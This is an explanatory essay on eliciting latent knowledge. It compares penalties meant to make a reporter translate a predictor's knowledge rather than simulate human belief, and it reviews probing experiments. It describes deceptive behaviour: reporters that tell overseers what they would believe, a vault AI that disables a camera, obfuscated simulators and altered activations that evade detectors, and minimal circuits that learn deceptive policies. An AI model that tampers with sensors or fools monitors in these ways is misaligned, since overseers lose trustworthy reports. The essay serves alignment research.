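Here xᵢ is the list of activations for example i, yᵢ is its label, and p is the probability the probe gives that label. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a label with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. This objective has the same form as an answer loss plus a penalty, but both terms are in bits, so there is no need to choose the weight λ.

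On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, the description length was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random tags, although the accuracies were 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. Accuracy was misleading on the embeddings themselves, where the probe scored 93.7 per cent on real tags and 96.3 on random ones. Description length still distinguished them, at 163 kilobits for real tags and 267 for random ones. Voita and Titov's training method also removed units the probe didn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers, the probe on ELMo's first layer kept 55 and 35 for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones.

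A second code, used to check these results, never transmits the probe. Sender and receiver train identical probes on a small first block of labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on all the labels so far, and continue. The total message is short if the probe learns from few examples. Both codes gave similar results, which suggests that needing a small probe and needing little data reflect the same regularity in the activations.

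### The case against weak probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should not restrict probes at all. If the aim is to find out how much the activations R reveal about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's prediction error can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

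The same paper then shows that a language model's activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence. If information were all that mattered, there would be no reason to look inside the network. The state that a predictor computes from the early footage and the proposed actions likewise contains no more information about a theft than those inputs do, but it may make the theft much easier to find. Any objective that relies on this needs a measure of how easy a fact is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field should define ease of extraction more formally.

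Two replies defend some limit on complexity. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that learned the task also holds in information theory. They also found that control tasks and the baseline Pimentel and colleagues had proposed as an alternative select very similar probes. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, then showed that neither accuracy nor simplicity works alone. With only the simplest probes, BERT, a large language model, usually did worse than a code that just identifies each word, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which this code makes trivial to read.

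They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping the probes that no other probe beats on both. This helps researchers compare networks, but developers can't use it to decide which reporter to deploy. They also point out that description length depends on a prior, the probability that researchers assign to each probe before seeing data. Someone can always choose a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple.

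*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a problem with control tasks. It tested a method that reads properties from a language model through prompts. The method reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags. Selectivity ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe, since the network's own representations may help.

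A more basic limitation is that high selectivity doesn't show which of the two reporters a probe has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still teaches that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. But a network can also represent "what a person would believe about the diamond" in an orderly way. A small probe that reads this representation would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it gives the wrong answer whenever a theft fools the camera.

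### How simple are translations in current models?

A linear probe is enough for many of the categories researchers have tried. *AdaptiveK* (2025) summarises work that found directions in language models for places and dates, political ideology, the state of a game, and truthfulness. For sentiment, changing the activations along a single direction made the output more positive or negative. If a linear probe were enough for every category, the direct translator would be very short and the large-predictor counterexample would not arise.

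Some features of language models are exceptions because they need more than one dimension, according to a demonstration cited in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which also relies on linear probes. The successes also come from categories that people can label, so they are weaker evidence about facts people can't label, such as an undetected theft.

Some recent probes pass stricter controls than assigning each word a random label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on the real labels shuffled among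 states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot be the whole explanation. This control works because the researchers knew which rival feature to control for.

The simplest probe often learns a category that merely accompanied the right one in training. *Probing the Probes* (2025) looked for this problem in concept activation vectors, such as the one for "striped". The researchers trained a linear probe for a concept and collected 50 examples that it wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a second direction on those mistakes to detect correlated features instead of the concept, and compared it with the original probe's direction. They report that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

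*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found a similar weakness in probes that grade learners' writing in a foreign language. On new texts from the collections used in training, the probes' average agreement with the human grades was 0.587, where 1 is perfect. On texts from other collections, performance fell by 37.9 per cent. The researchers think the probes had learned which language and topics went with high grades. In work on detecting deception, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also warns that probes may pick up surface features, and it cites evidence that good results on familiar data can carry over unevenly to new data.

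A small probe can cause these failures, without an enormous predictor or a full human simulator, if it reads some property that happened to match the labels. A simplicity penalty may favour this probe if the property is easier to read than the intended category. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that even a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Checking that requires changing the activations, and an unrestricted mapping can cause the same problem there as an unrestricted probe.

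### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A long translator might still be preferable if its length also gave us information about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might test whether node 38 equals node 187. That test works only if the two nodes mean what the translator assumes, so most changes to the predictor would make the translator's answers meaningless. The human simulator reads only the video, so it keeps giving sensible answers for any predictor that represents video in the same way. This suggests penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

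Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the proposed algorithm searches for one alternative. Starting from the real predictor, gradient descent looks for a predictor that is as simple as possible while the reporter's answers about its forecasts still look right to people. The penalty is then:

penalty = L(real predictor) − L(alternative) + size of the reporter

L is a predictor's size plus a measure of how badly the predictor fits the reporter. When the reporter is the human simulator, the search can find a much simpler alternative to the real predictor, so the difference in L between the two is large. The difference is small for the direct translator, because an alternative that fits it must keep much of the real predictor's structure.

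The search needs safeguards. A predictor that rules out anything interesting happening is simple and easy to fit, so the measure of fit must also depend on whether the predictor assigns reasonable probabilities to events. A reporter could also lower its penalty by making the alternative hard to find.

A simplified calculation shows when the idea should work. Let P, T and S be the lengths of the predictor, translator and simulator. Let I be the length of the part of the translator that also describes the predictor, which we need to count only once.

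- Predictor and direct translator together: P + T − I
- Predictor and human simulator together: P + S

Choosing the simplest mapping selects the translator if T − I is less than S, so even a very long translator can be selected if most of it describes the predictor. But the saving I cannot be larger than P, so it is small when the predictor is short, and the translator is never selected when T is greater than P + S. In the Game of Life, for example, the predictor's laws fit in a few lines, while the pattern for one object may take millions of cells. A network with a huge number of nodes can also have a short description if it reuses the same parameters many times.

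Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that exploits a penalty for working with many predictors. It memorises one predictor and makes a quick, random spot check for it before each question. If the check passes, it answers as the human simulator would. Otherwise it answers nonsense. It therefore works with only that predictor and scores very well on the penalty. Memorising the predictor adds its length to the reporter, which is a small addition when the predictor is simple. If the penalty gave more weight to fitting few predictors than to the reporter's size, memorising could improve the overall score even for a long predictor, and Christiano and colleagues say that the two terms must have equal weight.

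A realistic predictor may never be that simple, because it has to represent the world's starting conditions as well as its laws. Those conditions include people, and therefore all of the predictor's information about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, though they don't consider the question completely settled. The human simulator describes how people think just as well as the translator does, so both reporters get the same credit for that part, and the rest of the predictor must still offset the difference between them.

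### Looking for a human model inside the reporter

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest suggested testing more directly for the human simulator. If it contains a model of how people think, developers could look for that model and penalise any reporter that has it. They might train a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, measure how small a change would make the reporter predict that behaviour well, or compare the reporter's structure with that of a network known to predict people. The behaviour couldn't be the training answers, because every good reporter predicts those. Developers could instead use the answers people give when unsure, or how unsure they say they are.

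The counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are deliberately obscured. Cryptographers study indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that would scramble a program so thoroughly that having its code would be little more useful than being able to run it. The Alignment Research Center notes that many people think this is possible, and that much weaker scrambling would defeat the tests entrants proposed. The second network would learn nothing useful from the scrambled activations, and turning the reporter into a general model of human behaviour could be harder than training such a model from scratch.

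A related proposal was to penalise any reporter that a small change could make compatible with many predictors. The aim was to catch the reporter that memorises its predictor. Scrambling defeats this penalty too, because removing the spot check from a scrambled program may be as hard as learning a new human simulator.

Scrambling makes a program longer and slower, so the counterexample works only if the plain simulator is much simpler than the translator. If the translator is simpler, an ordinary complexity penalty already selects it. A detector could help when the plain simulator is simpler than the translator but the scrambled one isn't. This doesn't settle whether training would ever produce a scrambled simulator, though *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* cites experiments in which altered activations got past safety probes while the models still produced the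 same harmful outputs.

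## Does choosing the fastest mapping work?

Developers could penalise a reporter for the time it takes to answer instead of for its length. The predictor has to work out where the thief and the diamond are to forecast footage of a theft, so the direct translator only needs to look up the result. The human simulator starts from the footage and runs inference over the whole human Bayes net, even when the question concerns a single node. Christiano and colleagues think this looks like much more work, so a penalty on time might select the direct translator.

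The pseudocode measures how long the reporter takes to answer and uses that time as the penalty. This works only if the reporter's parameters affect how long it takes. An ordinary network sends every input through the same layers, so a translator and a simulator with the same architecture would take equally long and receive the same penalty. The architecture therefore has to let the reporter stop early or skip some of the computation.

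Gradient descent also requires a measure of how a small change in the parameters would change the penalty, and a clock reading can't provide one. Christiano and colleagues would therefore calculate the time from the architecture and the input. Suppose a reporter can stop after any layer, and its parameters set the probability pₖ that it stops after layer k. The expected number of layers is Σ k·pₖ, which varies smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can reduce it.

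### Easy questions favour the simulator

The objection that ruled out choosing the simplest mapping can also be raised against choosing the fastest. If the predictor's Bayes net has ten trillion nodes, answering almost any question may require looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if each node takes little. In the Game of Life calculation, translation likewise took more computation than simulation once the objects were large enough.

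But the simulator's running time isn't fixed in the way its description length is. Exact inference in a realistic human Bayes net would take far too long, so the simulator has to approximate, and its answers improve with more computation. The translator reuses the inference the predictor has already done. A larger predictor has done more inference, so this advantage might grow as fast as the time translation takes.

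That depends on the training questions. If they need only easy inference, the simulator can answer them all perfectly with a fixed amount of computation, while translation needs more computation as the predictor grows. Beyond some predictor size, translation is again slower.

Some inference problems are too hard for anyone to solve exactly. Christiano and colleagues give the example of recovering a message from its encrypted form. However, the simulator only has to solve problems that affect its training score, and people choose training questions they can answer with confidence.

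### What would a hard enough question look like?

Suppose an operator writes a message, encrypts it, shows the ciphertext to the camera, and labels the example with the original message. A simulator that sees only the ciphertext can't produce this correct label. But the predictor can't break the encryption either, so its activations don't contain the message for the translator to find. Both reporters get the question wrong, so the example favours neither.

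A useful question has an answer that is hard to infer from the footage, but that the predictor has already inferred because it helps with the forecast. A person also has to know the answer so they can label it. For example, an operator might hide the diamond inside a complicated machine whose movements depend on where the diamond is. If the predictor works out the location to forecast the movements, the translator can read it directly, while the simulator has to reason backwards from the footage.

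Even this might not produce a translator. Christiano and colleagues add that translation must also be an efficient way to save time, with no other change to the simulator saving more. A simulator could look up the diamond's location in the predictor whenever such a machine appears, and rely on human inference for everything else. It would answer the machine questions quickly and still miss a theft hidden from the camera. The hard training questions would have to make this kind of patching slower than translating in general.

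Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample more hopeful than earlier ones because they couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage. They would also accept a reporter that wasn't fully honest. If the fastest reporter used direct translation as one of several methods, training would at least have found the translator, and developers could try to separate it from the rest.

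### How expensive can translation become?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued that the problem is intractable if the correct translation can take an unlimited amount of computation. A solution therefore needs some reason to think that it can't. The answer depends on what it means for the predictor to know something, and Demski distinguished three levels, of which level 3 is the hardest for a reporter:

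| Level | The predictor knows a fact if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unlimited computation could infer the fact from the predictor's activity | A predictor that represents how dominoes are arranged also "knows" how they will fall, and the reporter has to work it out |
| 2 | A short, fast program could compute the fact from the predictor's activity | Training may be unable to find the program |
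| 1 | The predictor also represents that it has the information | Demski had no formal definition |

Level 2 excludes information that is present but unusable. Someone who owns a readable book about a sorting algorithm can use the algorithm, but someone who owns an encrypted copy can't. Demski's provisional definition considers programs that read a record of the predictor's computation. Each program reports whether it can decide the fact in this situation and, if so, what the answer is. If the program has length K and running time T, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the fact when:

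K + log T < L

With logarithms to base 2, a program of length 6 that takes 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9, so the fact counts as known for any L above 9. Doubling the running time raises the score by one, as does adding one unit of length. The definition allows a program to give no answer in some situations, since the diamond's location may count as known in some and not in others. But any answer it gives must be right, so a translation whose answers are correct 95 per cent of the time doesn't count.

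Level 1 might make the correct translation easier to find as well as to run. Demski proposed that a system can deceive people only if it represents that it could tell them the truth, so a reporter might prevent deception without extracting everything at level 2.

Christiano replied with a narrower definition of knowledge, in which the predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact, because doing so lowers its loss. The translator then shouldn't need to be much more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus an amount that depends on the human's model. The translator could still grow without limit as predictors grow, but training the two together might take little more compute than training the predictor alone.

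A later essay building on Demski's analysis objected that Christiano's definition leaves out the cases that matter most. Once the predictor forecasts that a screen will hide the pedestal, nothing behind the screen affects the footage, so the predictor doesn't need to track whether the diamond is still there. A predictor could also represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside the vault. The essay proposed splitting a question into smaller ones until the predictor has already computed the answer to each. The computation needed to combine those answers is then an upper limit on the computation needed to answer the original question. This limits the computation a translator needs for any finite list of questions, but not for the infinitely many questions people can ask.

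The objection about the screen is less damaging in the SmartVault case than it looks. The forecast depends on the screen being there, so even under Christiano's definition, the predictor counts as knowing that the camera no longer shows the room. A reporter that reported this would give people enough reason to reject the plan.

However, none of these limits makes the translator the faster reporter. A translator that needs no more compute than a predictor with ten trillion nodes may be practical to run but still much slower than a simulator that answers easy questions.

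### Trading speed against simplicity

A strong enough penalty on time can favour a reporter that memorises the training answers and looks them up. Evan Hubinger gave an example with perfect spheres bouncing in a box. If most collisions in training are between close neighbours, the fastest program checks only nearby spheres, and it fails once the spheres start to mix. The simplest program checks every pair and keeps working. Developers could penalise length as well as time to discourage such shortcuts, but this brings back the original problem that the translator may be very long. It isn't clear that the right balance between the two penalties exists for every predictor.

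Which mapping is fastest also depends on how the developers measure speed. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* gives an example with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. For an input of length N, one recognition task takes time proportional to N log N on a machine with one tape but only N on a machine with two, so the best algorithm for a task can depend on the machine. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) also distinguishes the average number of steps a Turing machine takes from the size and depth of a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates.

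Circuit size, the number of gates, is attractive because it measures description length and computation together. A program can reuse one instruction a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each use. Developers therefore don't have to choose how to weigh computation against length, although nobody has shown that circuit size balances them correctly.

In 2022 Hubinger proposed combining circuit size with a corrected version of the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors. It also requires the reporter's answers to be consistent. Among reporters that meet this requirement and fit the labels, the approximate cost of a reporter f is:

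cost(f) = c(f) + c(M) − c(M_f)

Here c counts gates, M is the real predictor, and M_f is the smallest predictor with which f would still answer the training questions correctly. The translator depends on the whole predictor, so Hubinger assumes that M_f is M itself. The simulator needs only H, the part of the predictor that models people. The translator therefore has the lower cost when:

c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(M) − c(H)

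Suppose the predictor has 1,000 gates, 100 of which model people, and the simulator has 400. If training penalized only circuit size, it would reject a translator with 1,200 gates. Under the new rule, the translator's penalty is 1,200 and the simulator's is 400 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,300, so training would select the translator. Training would still reject a translator with 1,500 gates.

This proposal deals with the simulator that memorises the predictor and gives nonsense answers for any other predictor. Each gate the simulator checks adds at least one gate to the reporter and only one to M_f, so the simulator gains nothing by checking. A cleverer simulator might identify the predictor without inspecting every gate, perhaps by testing the results of a few computations. Hubinger thought such a test would be hard to build but couldn't rule it out. He also left open how to turn the rule into a training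 procedure.

Finding the smallest circuit may be infeasible. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* cites computer scientist Rahul Santhanam's result that, if an unproven conjecture is true, an efficient general method for finding the smallest circuit would mean that private-key encryption is impossible. Training could aim for a circuit that is close to the smallest, but then it might select the simulator when the translator is only slightly smaller.

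### When the smallest circuit searches for a solution

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, had already argued that the smallest circuit for a task can pursue the wrong aim. Christiano had suggested that the fastest solution to a problem would never involve deception. A deceptive system does well in training to serve some other goal, so it has to spend time checking whether training is over. A strong time penalty might remove that extra step.

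Hubinger's argument concerns circuits that learn. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit that does well across a collection of tasks, such as "classify this image according to these examples", first searches for a suitable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it, and that for at least one task the policy it finds is deceptive. The collection can be combined into a single task that starts at random in one of the original tasks and stays there. A circuit does well on the combined task exactly when it does well on average across the collection, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The smallest circuit for the combined task therefore sometimes behaves deceptively.

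The penalty makes the search fast, but the fastest search might look for simple policies instead of the fastest one because simple policies are easier to find. Hubinger worried that many simple policies pursue the wrong goal.

The proof is valid only if such a collection exists. A commenter pointed out that the combining step doesn't use search or anything specific to deception, so the argument depends entirely on the starting assumption. Another asked why a minimal circuit would search at all when it could contain the finished policies and a rule for choosing among them. Hubinger answered that, with enough tasks, storing the policies takes a larger circuit than learning does. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also raises doubts about the proof.

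The same problem could arise if the predictor trains small models while it runs, for example to simulate a new kind of object quickly. The reporter would then need an inner reporter to interpret each of these models. Christiano and colleagues worry that the reporter would search for whatever answers questions as a human would, and so end up with a human simulator. A speed penalty on the outer reporter rewards it for finding an inner reporter quickly, whether or not that inner reporter translates correctly.

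### Speed penalties in practice

None of these works reports an experiment that limits a reporter's computation and then tests whether it translates or simulates. The closest evidence is Hewitt and Liang's finding that shrinking a probe's hidden layer, which reduces its computation, makes the probe more selective. But their probes labelled parts of speech, which doesn't require choosing between what is true and what an observer would believe.

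Hubinger also drew on experiments on network size. As researchers make a network larger, its performance on new data often improves, then gets worse, then improves again. Performance tends to be worst near the size where the network first fits all its training data. If size stands in for computation time, choosing the fastest network that fits the data would select one near this point. But these experiments mostly varied the width of the layers, which changes the total computation and not the number of sequential steps. Networks with quite different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might do less harm. That would make such a penalty practical, but it wouldn't make the translator shallower than the simulator.

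## Does restricting what the mapping reads work?

A penalty on computation time counts only the reporter's own computation. It excludes the work of producing the predicted footage, which the predictor has already done, and the human simulator needs little besides that footage. Developers could instead restrict which activations the reporter reads. The direct translator depends on the variables that cause the footage, such as where the thief and the diamond are, while the human simulator depends on the footage itself.

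Christiano and colleagues note that the predictor computes the video last, after its causes, because no further computation is needed once it has a forecast. They call the video "downstream" of the other variables. If a reporter needs the finished video to determine where the diamond is, it probably isn't reading the diamond's location.

### Charging for late activations

Christiano and colleagues' proposal lets the reporter choose which activations to read, then charges it for everything the predictor had to compute to produce them. For each question:

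penalty = C(A) + R

Here A is the set of activations the reporter reads, C(A) is the computation the predictor needs to produce all of them, and R is the reporter's computation. This is similar to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of the network and preferring the outputs on early layers. Without R, the reporter would minimize the objective by reading only the predictor's inputs, which require no computation to produce, and redoing the predictor's work itself.

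Suppose the predictor works forward through time and uses 100 units of computation on each minute of a ten-minute video. In minute 4 a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond. In minute 9 the screen rips in view of the camera. The question is whether the diamond is in the room at the end of minute 4. The direct translator needs only the first four minutes of the predictor's computation, but the human simulator needs all ten, because a person's answer depends on whether the screen rips. If translation itself takes 50 units and human inference takes 20, an ordinary time penalty selects the simulator. The new penalty also counts the predictor's computation that each one needs, so it selects the translator, which totals 450 units against the simulator's 1,020.

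A very large predictor is also less of a problem than under the earlier penalties, because the simulator's penalty now includes the predictor's computation.

The pseudocode has the same effect without tracking which activations the reporter reads. The predictor builds each forecast from its inputs and a list of random numbers, which determine everything it treats as chance, such as whether a guard turns round. Developers give the reporter the early footage, the actions and the random numbers, but none of the predictor's intermediate activations, and penalise the reporter for the time it takes to answer. To use a later variable, the reporter has to recompute it and everything it depends on.

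### When the belief comes before the truth

The penalty fails when the predictor's early activations reveal what a person will believe but not yet what is true.

If reading each further activation carries a large penalty, the reporter with the lowest penalty works through the predictor's computation from the beginning and stops as soon as it can answer. At each point it can search for an argument that the answer is already certain enough, perhaps by running a faster, rougher simulation of the rest of the video. This search is worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds, as long as one success avoids a lot of computation.

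An honest reporter would stop only when it found an argument about where the diamond really is. A bad reporter can lower its penalty by also stopping when it finds that a person will believe the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who disables the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Say he disables the camera in minute 2 and decides about the theft in minute 4. After two minutes of the predictor's computation, the theft is still undecided, but it is already certain that nobody would notice it. With 60 units for the search, the bad reporter's penalty is 260, compared with 450 for the translator. The bad reporter answers that the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber then takes it.

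Training selects this reporter only if the shortcut saves time on some of the training examples. For example, a robber might disable the camera and then give up, in which case the person who labels the video would say "safe" and happen to be right. The reporter could stop even earlier, saying "yes" as soon as it is unlikely that anyone will be sure the diamond has gone, because training penalises only answers that people confidently reject.

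The SmartVault could also do the tampering itself. A plan that disables the camera early would get a good rating because the reporter would then output that the diamond is safe.

Like the fastest reporters, this reporter may still contain a translator for cases where the truth becomes clear first. Christiano and colleagues are less hopeful about small models that the predictor trains while it runs. Searching for a way to read each one would take far more computation than producing the final answer, so a penalty on total computation would do little to control which activations the answer depends on.

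### Reading fewer activations

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest wanted to limit how many activations the reporter reads, whenever the predictor computes them.

In another version, the reporter chooses which activations to read for each input, and the penalty grows with the number it reads. The robber example defeats this version too, because a few activations may be enough to show that the camera will keep displaying the diamond, while many more are needed to show whether the diamond is gone. Some entrants therefore added a second network, a reconstructor, which tries to predict the footage from the activations the reporter reads. The penalty rises when the reconstructor succeeds. However, a person's belief about one diamond contains much less information than a whole video, so the activations that reveal the belief may sometimes reveal less of the footage than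 the activations that reveal the truth.

The developers could choose a small, fixed set of activations in advance for each question. This would suit the Game of Life predictor, where the presence of an object depends only on the cells around one place at one time. The reporter could no longer switch to whichever activations reveal a person's belief with the least computation. But a predictor might keep a list of sentences in some internal language and add each fact as it comes up. The sentence about the diamond could be the twelfth entry in one situation and the four-thousandth in another, so no small fixed set would reliably include it. The reporter would have to search the list, which means again letting it choose which activations to read.

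Developers could train many reporters, each on a random subset of the activations, and hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This is unlikely to work if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations, simulation needs ten others, and each activation has a 99.9 per cent chance of being in the subset. About 37 per cent of subsets allow translation, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, but about 99 per cent of those also allow simulation. Developers would have to work out which reporters were trained on the remaining 1 per cent. If the predictor stored the footage in two places, that share would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

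Dropping related activations together might improve these odds. The Alignment Research Center thinks such schemes could work better in practice but that the same counterexamples still apply.

### Language models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of layer matters in real networks. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another dataset, he decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second by checking the second for words such as "not" and "never". The researchers fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets, for a total of 96 fine-tuned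 models.

Linear probes were trained on each layer with Alice's prompts and then applied to Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe learns to read. The two can differ on Bob's prompts.

Probes on the early layers found little sign of either the correct answer or the model's output. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer for Bob's prompts, even though the model itself gave the wrong one. Results in the later layers were less predictable, and some probes matched the model's output.

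This led Mallen and colleagues to a rule for choosing a layer. They take the best probe's AUROC on Alice's prompts, subtract 0.5 (the score from random guessing), and select the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95 per cent of that margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, a layer needs at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88 to qualify. The rule requires no labels for Bob's prompts, but the researchers adopted it partly because they had seen how the probes performed on those prompts.

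To measure how well a probe transferred, they compared it with two reference probes on the final layer. The upper one learned from true labels on Alice's prompts, and the lower one learned from Bob's labels on Bob's prompts:

gap recovered = (AUROC of probe − AUROC of lower reference) / (AUROC of upper reference − AUROC of lower reference)

In the hardest test, the probes learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to answer the hardest quarter of Bob's.

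| Type of probe | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |

A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activations for false examples to the average for true ones. A contrast-pair probe reads the activations from two copies of the prompt, one ending in each possible answer. The best probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, between references of 0.53 and 0.87. Recovery varied widely across datasets, from 92 per cent on product reviews to 40 per cent on science questions. On two datasets, about capital cities and authors, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so there was almost no gap to recover and the percentages mean little.

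The last layer still contained the true answer. A probe trained there on Bob's prompts with true labels scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. So a late-layer probe that failed on Bob's prompts had learned the wrong direction from Alice's examples, even though a right one existed.

Mallen and colleagues also tried the reverse, training probes on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts. On Alice's prompts, these probes didn't simply follow the model's output either. This suggests that the middle layers represent Bob's answer even when the model is about to give Alice's, and a human simulator could use such a representation.

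The experiment is easier than the SmartVault because Alice's prompts include questions that Bob gets wrong, so a probe that read Bob's answer would fit its training labels badly. The main thing a probe could read instead of the truth was the model's own output, which a network computes last, so reading an earlier layer helped to avoid it. In the SmartVault, a probe could instead read what a person will believe, which fits every correct label and may be available in early layers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a model whose internal process always differs from the truth-tracking one but gives wrong answers only where people can't check.

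The pattern of probe outputs across layers could also help people decide when to distrust a model, but they would still have to find out what was true. The researchers recorded the outputs of the probes on all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was for each new question. With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

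### How early does the truth appear?

A reporter can read a fact from an early layer only if the network has already worked it out there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they consistently rated true statements as false and false ones as true.

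The early probes found a direction whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7 this direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10 per cent for a general direction that works for both kinds of sentence. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers the general direction was stronger. An objective that rewarded reading as early as possible would have selected layer 4, because the problem with negation did not show up in the training statements.

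Other facts become readable only in much later layers. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the probe at layer 12 scored only about 0.65, and probes performed best in later layers. Statements that required counting cities in a list also became readable late. Developers therefore can't choose one layer that suits every question. Even at layer 25, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on those same statements. Poulis and colleagues caution that the harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

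Researchers disagree about what happens to the truth in the later layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model it tested. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a probe reached 94 per cent at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, after which the information either disappeared or stopped being linearly readable. *DePass* (2025) found that accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90 per cent in the middle-to-late layers. These experiments used different statements, which may explain some of the disagreement. A penalty on late activations requires only that the truth appear before whatever the developers want the reporter to avoid, even if the truth also remains in later layers.

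The answer a model will give can appear quite early too. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements either honestly or deceptively, and trained probes to predict whether the model would output "True" or "False". Probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B under both instructions. The researchers take this to mean that the factual signal survives and later layers reverse the answer.

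Their probes can't establish this, because they were trained on the model's answers rather than on whether the statements were true. On simple affirmative statements, Llama answered correctly 97 per cent of the time under the honest instruction and 10 per cent under the deceptive one. Within either condition, a probe for truth and a probe for the intended answer would therefore look much the same, apart from a change of sign. For statements about cities, Long and colleagues also found that the model's internal features differed most between honest and deceptive prompts around layers 10 to 15, so the instruction had already affected the layers where the probes did best.

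*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) separates truth from output more cleanly. Its models give an ally the response that matches the truth and give a rival the opposite response. A probe trained only on ally examples ranked true and false correctly for rivals in the earlier layers but backwards in the later ones. A probe trained with true labels for both roles stayed accurate in the later layers, so the truth was still linearly readable there. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' result for the final layer. It also suggests that better labels can replace an early-layer restriction, but only if someone can label the rival examples. The equivalent examples in the SmartVault are thefts that nobody notices, so people can't label them correctly.

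In a version of the task that required the model to infer the truth, even the probe trained on both roles performed at chance through layer 16. A reporter restricted to those layers would have had no linearly readable answer to translate.

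## Do consistency checks expose a wrong mapping?

In all the training described so far, people judge the reporter's answers one situation at a time, but they could also compare its answers across situations. Suppose the SmartVault's actions and the footage are almost the same in two forecasts, but a person can see the tampering in only one of them. A human simulator reports tampering in that forecast and none in the other. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that the mismatch could reveal that the reporter is a human simulator.

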